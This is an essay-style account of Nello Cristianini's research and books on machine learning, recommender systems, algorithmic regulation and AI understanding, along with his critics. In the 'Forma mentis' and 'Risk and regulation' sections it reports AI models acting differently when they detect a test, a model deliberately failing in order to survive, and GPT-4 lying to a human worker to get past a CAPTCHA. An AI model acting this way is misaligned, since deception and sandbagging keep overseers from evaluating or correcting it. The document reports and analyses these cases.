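A system that steers people works better if it can distinguish between them. In *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, Burr and Cristianini (2019) reviewed 26 studies on 17 kinds of psychological characteristic, including emotions, intelligence, personality and depression. In most of the studies, researchers gave a group of people a psychological test, collected samples of their behaviour, and trained a program to predict the test result from the behaviour. They could then apply the program to people who had never taken the test. Cristianini had used the same method, supervised learning, to predict the functions of yeast genes.

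The best-known example is a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues of 58,466 Facebook users and the 55,814 things they could "like". The researchers compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers and fitted standard regression models. The model could distinguish a random Democrat from a random Republican 85 per cent of the time. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of a high intelligence test score. Predictions of intelligence correlated at 0.39 with test scores, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between people. An advertiser choosing among millions could profit from such predictions, but they are unreliable for any one person.

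Performance can also drop sharply on new data. One program in the review recognised emotions in 95.7 per cent of faces from the photo collection that supplied its training examples, but only 65.4 per cent across different collections. Burr and Cristianini accept that many of the reported accuracies were too low for practical use, and they did not assess the quality of the studies. Their review supports the view that machines can infer psychological traits better than chance, but their accuracy depends heavily on the trait and the data.

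Most of this research used what people post or like, whereas recommender systems mostly have data on what people read. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023), Simchon, Sutton and colleagues built a model to predict personality traits from what people read, using the Reddit activity and personality questionnaires of 1,105 people.

Knowing someone's personality helps to steer them only if it makes messages more effective. The 2018 paper cites a set of studies covering 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Burr and colleagues call this clear evidence that the technique can "significantly control" behaviour. "Control" is too strong a word, because the percentages are relative. If 10 people in 1,000 click on a generic advertisement, a 40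 per cent increase means that 14 do and 986 still don't. The extra clicks are nonetheless worth a lot of money to a seller.

### Platforms as social machines

In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) describe users as part of the machine, whereas in the argument so far the recommender and the user were separate parties. A social machine is a system of people and technical parts that interact in a structured way. An assembly line is an example, and its workers can do their jobs without knowing what the factory makes.

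In some social machines, people do useful work without intending to. In the online ESP game, two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Their best strategy is to type the most obvious description, so they label pictures while trying to win. The paper reports that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. That is 80,000 images per person, or one every 32 seconds day and night, so the figure must be a projection for 5,000 players who are always online.

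Recommender systems similarly get free labour from their users. Someone who picks one of ten suggested videos also helps the system choose what to show the next viewer. In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) argue that YouTube's recommender and its users together form an intelligent agent with its own goal, such as increasing viewing time, which the users need not share or know about.

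Whether this is right depends on what "agent" means. The 2021 paper defines an agent as any system that can choose among actions that affect its environment. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states determine the choice, and goal-driven if its choices do better than chance at bringing about some outcome. Ant colonies meet this standard, and the 2019 paper also counts thermostats as goal-driven. The word therefore doesn't imply that a system has a mind, and Burr and colleagues had already declined to say whether such systems are moral agents.

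The weak point is the phrase "some outcome". Cristianini and his co-authors adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", which makes every steady effect of a platform one of its goals, including anger if the platform makes its users angrier. A stricter test is to change what is rewarded and see whether the behaviour adapts. If people stopped clicking on angry posts, a click-driven recommender would promote something else, so clicks are its goal and anger is a side effect. A recommender passes this test, so it is fair to call it an agent. The description is also useful because it directs regulators' attention to the reward rather than to what the system currently recommends.

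The 2021 paper goes too far when it suggests that nobody, including the designers, controls such systems. It also says that a recommender's goal comes from outside the system. A company that sets the goal can change it or switch the system off, but it cannot foresee each recommendation or what happens when millions of people react to one another's choices. Firms are often responsible for products whose effects they could not predict in detail, so the question of who is responsible for a platform seems less open than the paper suggests.

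### Regulating society by algorithm

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed governing society the way ride-sharing apps govern drivers, with clear goals, constant measurement and quick adjustment. Cristianini and Scantamburlo asked what this would require. Engineers would call it a control system, in which a sensor measures the current state, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator pushes the state towards the target. For a society, the sensors would be data and ratings, and the actuators would be rewards and penalties tied to each person's score. By 2019 all these parts were in use somewhere.

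| Part | Example in 2019 |
|---|---|
| A lifelong identity that links separate records | Estonia's compulsory identity card |
| Scores that people give one another | Passengers' ratings of Uber drivers |
| Scores based on recorded behaviour | Credit scores in the United States and Germany |
| Penalties that follow from a record | Chinese blacklists that keep people off high-speed trains |

No country had combined all the parts into one system. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that this includes China, although many people assume otherwise. China's national system put people on lists but did not score them. One county, Suining, did start its citizens with 1,000 points and deduct 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, but it dropped its A-to-D grades after criticism in the state media. Even a country with all the parts would still need legal powers and public consent to combine them.

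They reply that nobody may ever have to decide, because a scoring system could begin as a voluntary service and become unavoidable through what they call "gravitational pull". Suppose that each person who joins loses 3 points of privacy. Each person who stays out loses 10 points multiplied by the share of people who have joined, because landlords and employers come to expect a score. If 20 per cent have joined, staying out means losing 2 points and is the better choice. If 40 per cent have joined, it means losing 4, so joining is better. Once membership passes 30 per cent, everyone joins, and everyone ends up 3 points worse off than if the service had never existed. Nobody can then do better by leaving alone, because they would lose 10 points, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

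The paper's real example, which is milder, is the ORCID number, which began as a way to tell apart researchers with the same name. Many journals now require ORCID numbers, and they link each name to citation counts, which nudges academics towards a common scoring system.

### Three shortcuts

In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini (2019) looks for the common origin of these problems. Early AI researchers hoped to discover the principles behind skills such as vision and language and then build them into machines. Decades of this work produced no usable translation or vision systems. According to Cristianini, the field succeeded after the late 1990s by taking three shortcuts, each of which avoided a difficulty left by the previous one.

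The first shortcut was to replace explicit models with statistical correlations. A translation program could store huge tables of matching phrases and contain no theory of grammar. This required enormous numbers of examples, which are expensive to make, so the second shortcut was to use data that already existed, such as web pages and translations. A learning system also needs feedback on its decisions, but users dislike filling in forms. The third shortcut was implicit feedback, which treats users' behaviour as a proxy for their opinions. Cristianini finds an example as early as 1996, when the designers of a search engine chose to record which results people followed instead of asking which were useful.

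Each shortcut created a problem. Relying on correlations without a model makes decisions hard to explain. Existing text carries the prejudices of its writers, as the group had found when it measured gender bias in word embeddings. Collecting implicit feedback requires constantly observing users, which threatens their privacy. It also creates the value-alignment problem of the gossip example, because the system is optimised for clicks when its users want something else. Cristianini calls the work of fixing these problems later "ethical debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for quick fixes that need expensive rework later.

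A footnote connects the chapter to his work on kernels by citing the 2001 paper on kernel-target alignment to show that the mismatch between a proxy and its target can be defined formally. If clicks and users' considered verdicts both label items +1 or −1 and agree on 80 per cent of them, the average product of the two labels is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the alignment of the tables built from them is 0.6², or 0.36. Agreement on half the items, as expected from coin-tossing, gives an alignment of zero. Measuring alignment this way requires collecting the verdicts, which the shortcut avoided, though a sample would be enough.

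Cristianini proposes undoing the shortcuts selectively. Lawmakers could require explainable models for some decisions even if they are less accurate, certify which data sets suit which uses, and in some areas allow systems to learn only from what users deliberately tell them. He admits that this would cost more and probably work less well, and that the AI industry would not exist without the shortcuts.

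This argument is persuasive as history, and it explains why small fixes such as debiasing have had limited success. It is less convincing as a complete account of causes. Data that experts label by hand can also be biased. Mass collection of personal data owes at least as much to advertising as to any training method, and Cristianini says that part of the solution may have to come from different business models. Explicit feedback is not a complete solution either, since people may give high ratings to whatever flatters them. He later expanded the argument in his book *The Shortcut*.

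### How large are the effects?

These papers establish that platforms have a reason to steer people and some means of doing it, but they provide less evidence about how large the effect is. On political polarisation, the studies that Burr and colleagues cite point to small effects. Facebook's feed slightly reduced how much opposing political content people saw, but their choice of friends reduced it more. Among 50,000 American web users, social media and search were associated with both more ideological segregation and more exposure to opposing views. Polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among people over 75, who use the internet least. This research all predates the short-video feeds that now take up much of people's time online.

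Since then, much of the research on machine persuasion has moved to chatbots and has found large effects. In the British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted political opinions by roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for a written message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift remained a month later. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts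 in written conversations.

In most of these experiments, people sat through a conversation meant only to persuade them, which they might avoid outside an experiment. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in both the United States and Britain found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when it tried to persuade them. People in Britain were also less willing to take part in it.

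A single conversation is also a poor test of the slow changes in belief that Burr and colleagues feared. Even a chatbot that argued covertly for weeks would differ from a recommender. It would have an opinion to promote and could act only when its subject came up, while a recommender acts on every visit. A recommender rewarded for clicks has no opinion to promote and can choose whatever works on each person from millions of items that other people made.

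Chatbots and recommenders also act at different stages of persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chatbot experiments mostly measure acceptance, while a recommender's power lies mainly in deciding which messages people receive. A recommender can take up an hour of someone's evening without changing their opinions, and the 2018 model predicts that it will pursue that time.

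## The Bath professorship and the books for general readers

Cristianini had moved from Bristol to Bath by March 2023, when AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023) introduced him as Bath's Professor of Artificial Intelligence. His University of Bath profile lists his research areas as machine learning, data science, computational social science, and the philosophy and regulation of AI. Some of this research continues his Bristol work. In 2025 he and five colleagues linked night-time tweeting to lower mental wellbeing in a British birth cohort, a group researchers follow from birth. The earlier Twitter study used anonymous messages, so it could not track individuals.

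Since 2023 he has also written four short books for general readers, all for the Italian publisher il Mulino. His view of machine understanding changed over the series. In the first book he stressed how much machines can do without any theory of their subject, and by the fourth he was asking how to study what they understand.

### *The Shortcut*: intelligence without human-like thought

In *The Shortcut* (*La scorciatoia* in Italian, 2023), Cristianini argues that machines became intelligent without thinking as people do. The argument rests on a broad definition of intelligence, which he described to Schiaffonati (2023) as the ability to pursue a goal sensibly in new situations that have no ready-made solution. A hen that crosses a road to escape a fox is intelligent in this sense, and so is a recommender that learns how to get clicks from a new user. The definition does not require consciousness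 or emotions.

His evidence is mostly historical and adds detail to the three shortcuts he had described in 2019. Fontanin (2024) retells two of the main episodes in *L’algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio*. Frederick Jelinek joined a speech group at IBM in 1972, when other researchers were writing grammar rules by hand. Their grammars kept growing, but the results stayed weak. Jelinek's group instead used a computer to estimate from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. A spelling corrector can work similarly, by replacing a very rare string of letters with a common one that looks like it.

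The second episode took place at Amazon, where human reviewers competed with a program called Amabot. If people who bought item A also bought C and D, the program suggested A and D to the next buyer of C. It cost less and sold more than the reviewers, whom Amazon soon dismissed.

These cases show that people can build systems that make useful predictions without having a theory themselves, though the finished system might still contain something like one. A table of which books are bought together plainly contains nothing about what is in them, but it is harder to tell what a large neural network contains. Cristianini's later books are largely about that difficulty.

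### *Machina Sapiens*: abilities that emerge with scale

Cristianini argues in *Machina Sapiens* (Italian 2024, English 2025) that models trained only to predict missing words gained an understanding of language and the world that lets them reason and plan. He traces these models to the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that can relate words far apart in a text. GPT-3, which is built on it, has 96 identical modules in a row. A sequence of words or word fragments goes into the first module, and a likely next word comes out of the last. The program adds this word to the sequence and repeats the process.

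Language describes the world, so a model that can estimate which sentences are plausible can also estimate which situations are plausible. To predict the last word of a detective story, for example, a program may need to work out who the murderer is. Cristianini holds that such abilities appear, without being programmed, once models pass a critical size. GPT-4 passed the SAT, the American university admission test, in 2023. It did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether a cough can stop a heart attack. GPT-4 got 60 per cent of these right, compared with 94 per cent for people.

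How sudden such a jump looks depends partly on the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each word right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will give a correct answer 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power 10). At 90 per cent per word the score is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. The score jumps although the underlying skill improves gradually. The abilities are still real, and nobody programmed them, but a steep curve is not enough evidence that they appear at a critical size.

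In *Turing alle spalle*, Donghi (2024) highlights the book's quotation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in December 2023 that the Turing test was behind us and nobody had noticed. A machine passes this test if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Cristianini uses a different standard for understanding. He told Anthony in January 2024 that something understands its environment if it knows what to expect there and can imagine the outcome of situations it has never observed. In a September interview with I Dialoghi di Trani (2024), he said that people are no longer the only ones with advanced knowledge of the world. He said the machines' understanding is unlike ours and lacks consciousness, but produces valid solutions to the same problems.

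### *Sovrumano*: beyond human experts

In *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman", 2025), Cristianini asks whether machines can equal and surpass people. One of his examples is ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015. It classified 96.4 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 94.9 per cent for people, according to Bonasera (2025) in *Macchine e noi*. ResNet therefore made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes, with an error rate of 3.6 per cent compared with 5.1 per cent for people.

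ResNet could only sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, so its performance does not show that it saw better than people in general. Cristianini presents it as a case of narrow AI, which performs extremely well but is extremely specialised. The book then moves on to general AI and the tests researchers design to measure it.

In December 2023 he had told Schiaffonati that machines were already superhuman in chess and Go, but that a "universal" intelligence, one that works on every problem in every environment, is impossible. That is compatible with the 2025 book, because a machine could be better than human experts at everything people care about and still fail on problems that no person has ever posed.

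CRC Press, which published the first two books in English, lists *Superhuman* at 128 pages with a 2027 copyright date. An Australian bookseller's pre-order page gives the release date as 3 November 2026.

### *Forma mentis*: how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

*Forma mentis* (Latin for "way of thinking") followed in 2026 and is about the researchers who try to find out how AI systems reach their answers. Donghi (2026), in *Verso un'etologia dell'IA*, recounts that the book opens at the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed as well as the top 11 per cent of contestants. AI has since gone far beyond this level, but Cristianini is interested in one problem that used a newly invented term, "sunny", for a line in the plane that is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For example, the line y = 2x is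 sunny, but y = 3 is not. The systems could not have seen the term before, yet they used it correctly in a proof, and nobody knew how they had done so.

The book's best-known experiment deals with a much simpler case. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have stored a direct link between Dallas, capitals and Austin because the words often occur together. This would fit the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without grasping what they mean. Or the model may first work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital. The answer is the same either way, so one has to look inside the model to tell which explanation is right.

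Anthropic's researchers looked for features, their term for groups of artificial neurons that become active together for one concept. "Dallas" strongly activated the feature for Texas, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. That feature and the one for "capital of" then activated the feature for Austin.

This alone would be weak evidence, because the Texas feature might become active without affecting the answer. So the researchers suppressed the neurons for Texas and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". When they activated the neurons for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". The prompt mentioned Dallas every time. If the answer had come from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state would not have produced the new state's capital.

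Training might lead to such a step because it reduces the number of links a model needs to store. A model that stores direct answers about 1,000 cities needs 1,000 links for each question, such as the state's capital or governor, so ten questions require 10,000. A model that first finds the state needs 1,000 links from cities to states and 50 more for each question, or 1,500 for the same ten questions.

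The experiment is good evidence against the claim that models only repeat stored text. It is weaker evidence of reasoning in a fuller sense, since each of the two steps could be a memorised fact and the Olympiad proofs were far longer. Cristianini has other evidence that models represent concepts. Some features respond to the same idea in English text, French text and pictures, and networks trained on simple sequences have formed internal maps of a game board.

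He therefore argues for an "ethology" of artificial systems, after the science of animal behaviour. He says some abilities exist only in a large enough network, so examining single connections cannot explain them. The name fits only part of his evidence, because the Dallas experiment altered neurons and is closer to neuroscience. Other examples in the book do concern behaviour, such as models that act differently when they detect a test. In a case from a 2025 OpenAI article, a model wrote in its private reasoning that it had to fail on purpose to survive. Such cases are also a problem for an ethologist, who relies on animals not knowing what the observer hopes to see. They are a good reason to combine behavioural tests with experiments on the network itself.

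### Risk and regulation

A machine that does exactly what someone asked for can still do harm. In *The Shortcut*, Cristianini recalls how Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, illustrated this with a horror story in which a man uses a talisman to wish for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Cristianini gave Anthony a modern version, in which a program that tries to get more clicks from teenagers learns to exploit the weaknesses of particular individuals.

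He considered the problem more serious when a system also chooses its own intermediate goals. *Machina Sapiens* describes a case from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, the model told a human worker that it had poor eyesight, although nobody had asked it to lie.

His views on regulation became more definite during 2023. In March he told AIhub that "we should really clarify all the facts" before legal regulation could be effective, and he asked how many studies of recommender systems scientists had completed. In May he published an article in The Conversation. According to its headline, anyone who calls AI an extinction risk needs to clarify how extinction could happen. In December he told Schiaffonati that licences and inspections were "not a taboo".

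In the same interview he rejected switching AI off. He thought it impossible, because societies have already dismantled some of the older infrastructure and competitors have no reason to give the technology up. He also thought it irresponsible, because people would lose medical uses, help with education and free translation. This is a strong argument against abandoning AI altogether, but it does not settle whether to withdraw a particular system or delay a new one. Licensing also has little effect unless somebody has the power to refuse a licence.

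In January 2024 he told Anthony that he was "very optimistic" about AI's impact on society, because his students were clever and thoughtful and because laws were on the way. People were acting before the damage was done, he said, which they had failed to do with the environment. He added that they needed to stay vigilant. According to Fondazione Pirelli (2024), he stressed the decisive role of rules in the epilogue of *Machina Sapiens*. In August 2024 he told Capocci (2024), in *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, that learning to control the technology would take some more years, and he advised prudence in the meantime.

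By 2026 he was talking less about laws and more about whether people can trust machines whose reasoning they cannot follow. He was due to speak on 25 September, the first day of the science festival Trieste Next. Zazoom's *Nella mente dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) records that the newspaper il manifesto announced the talk under a headline meaning "Inside the mind of artificial intelligence". The examples in *Forma mentis* of models that hide their abilities are more worrying than those he gave in January 2024, but his response is still constructive, a call to equip ourselves and create a new science.

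### Objections to "alien" minds

Italian reviewers have mostly praised the books for being clear and calm. In *Quello che l’intelligenza aliena non può fare per noi* (Nazione Indiana, 2023), Andrea Inglese wrote that Cristianini avoids both technological messianism and automatic predictions of catastrophe. The main complaints are about his vocabulary and what he leaves out.

In 2023 Cristianini suggested thinking of recommender systems as "alien" agents with their own goals, like the locusts and snails in a garden. He used the word to stop people from assuming that machines have human motives. In May 2026, in the newspaper la Repubblica, he described today's AI systems as "alien and primitive" minds, rather than parrots or human-like minds. The article started an argument on the mailing list of Nexa, a centre for internet research at the Politecnico di Torino.

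In karlessi and Pievatolo (2026), *Re: Forma mentis*, the list member karlessi called the phrase science fiction and pointed out that "primitive" implies that the minds will evolve. In karlessi's view, machines do not think, and scientists who say that "neurons" "recognise concepts" commit the anthropomorphism they complain about. These scientists, karlessi argued, should coin new words and study how people and machines change one another.

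"Alien" also fits badly with some of Cristianini's own evidence. In June 2022 he used Google Translate to put an English sentence about a president, a senator, a nurse and a doctor into Italian. The program made the nurse a woman and the other three men, though the English gave no genders. Fontanin repeated the test in January 2025 and got the same result. She compares AI to a mirror that magnifies human faults. That image describes what the models have learned better than "alien" does, though "alien" is more defensible as a description of how they process it.

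When Cristianini writes about machine "thoughts" in *Forma mentis*, he relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer helps to explain and predict its moves, not that the computer really has them. His argument justifies using the word "thoughts" as a tool for prediction, but it cannot show that machines have thoughts, the claim karlessi denies. The Dallas result does not depend on the word "thoughts", since one can describe it entirely in terms of groups of neurons and their effects on the answer.

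Maria Chiara Pievatolo objected to an analogy that Cristianini drew in the same newspaper article. A bat can catch up to a thousand mosquitoes an hour in the dark. Cristianini wrote that saying the bat is trying to get energy doesn't explain this, because a hungry mouse is trying to get energy too and catches none. A real explanation mentions the bat's sonar, its wings and a brain that processes echoes. He argued that saying a language model uses a mechanism that predicts the next word explains just as little.

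Pievatolo replied that Cristianini had confused two kinds of explanation. Getting energy is a purpose, while predicting the next word is an account of how something works, and Cristianini himself calls it a mechanism. She is right about the wording, but his point holds when restated. A model that links Dallas directly to Austin and a model that goes through Texas predict the same next word, so "it predicts the next word" is true of both and cannot explain how either of them does it.

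Bonasera, a historian of political thought at the University of Turin, argues that Cristianini treats AI as a race to overcome one technical barrier after another, in which politics matters only when a machine breaks a social norm. He says this leaves little room for how algorithms change working conditions or direct public and private money. He adds that algorithms that learn from social data reproduce the society that produced the data, even when they work as intended.

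The criticism is fair as a point about emphasis. Cristianini discusses bias at length, and in *Machina Sapiens* he describes the casual workers, often in poor countries, who label training data in a market worth about two billion euros in 2023. But he mentions them mainly to explain why labelled data are expensive, and in his books he writes much less about who profits from AI than about what it can do.

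### The Masi prize

In 2026 Cristianini won the Masi Civiltà Veneta Prize, which since 1981 has gone to people with ties to the historical Venetian territories. Fondazione Masi chose him for combining internationally recognised research in computer science and AI with "the perspective and acute sensitivity of a true humanist". The theme of that year's awards was the courage of responsibility, according to Fondazione Masi (2026), which set the ceremony for 16 October in the Valpolicella wine region. Il Giornale's *Ecco i vincitori della 45ª edizione del Premio Masi* (2026) lists the oncologist David Khayat and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders among the other winners.
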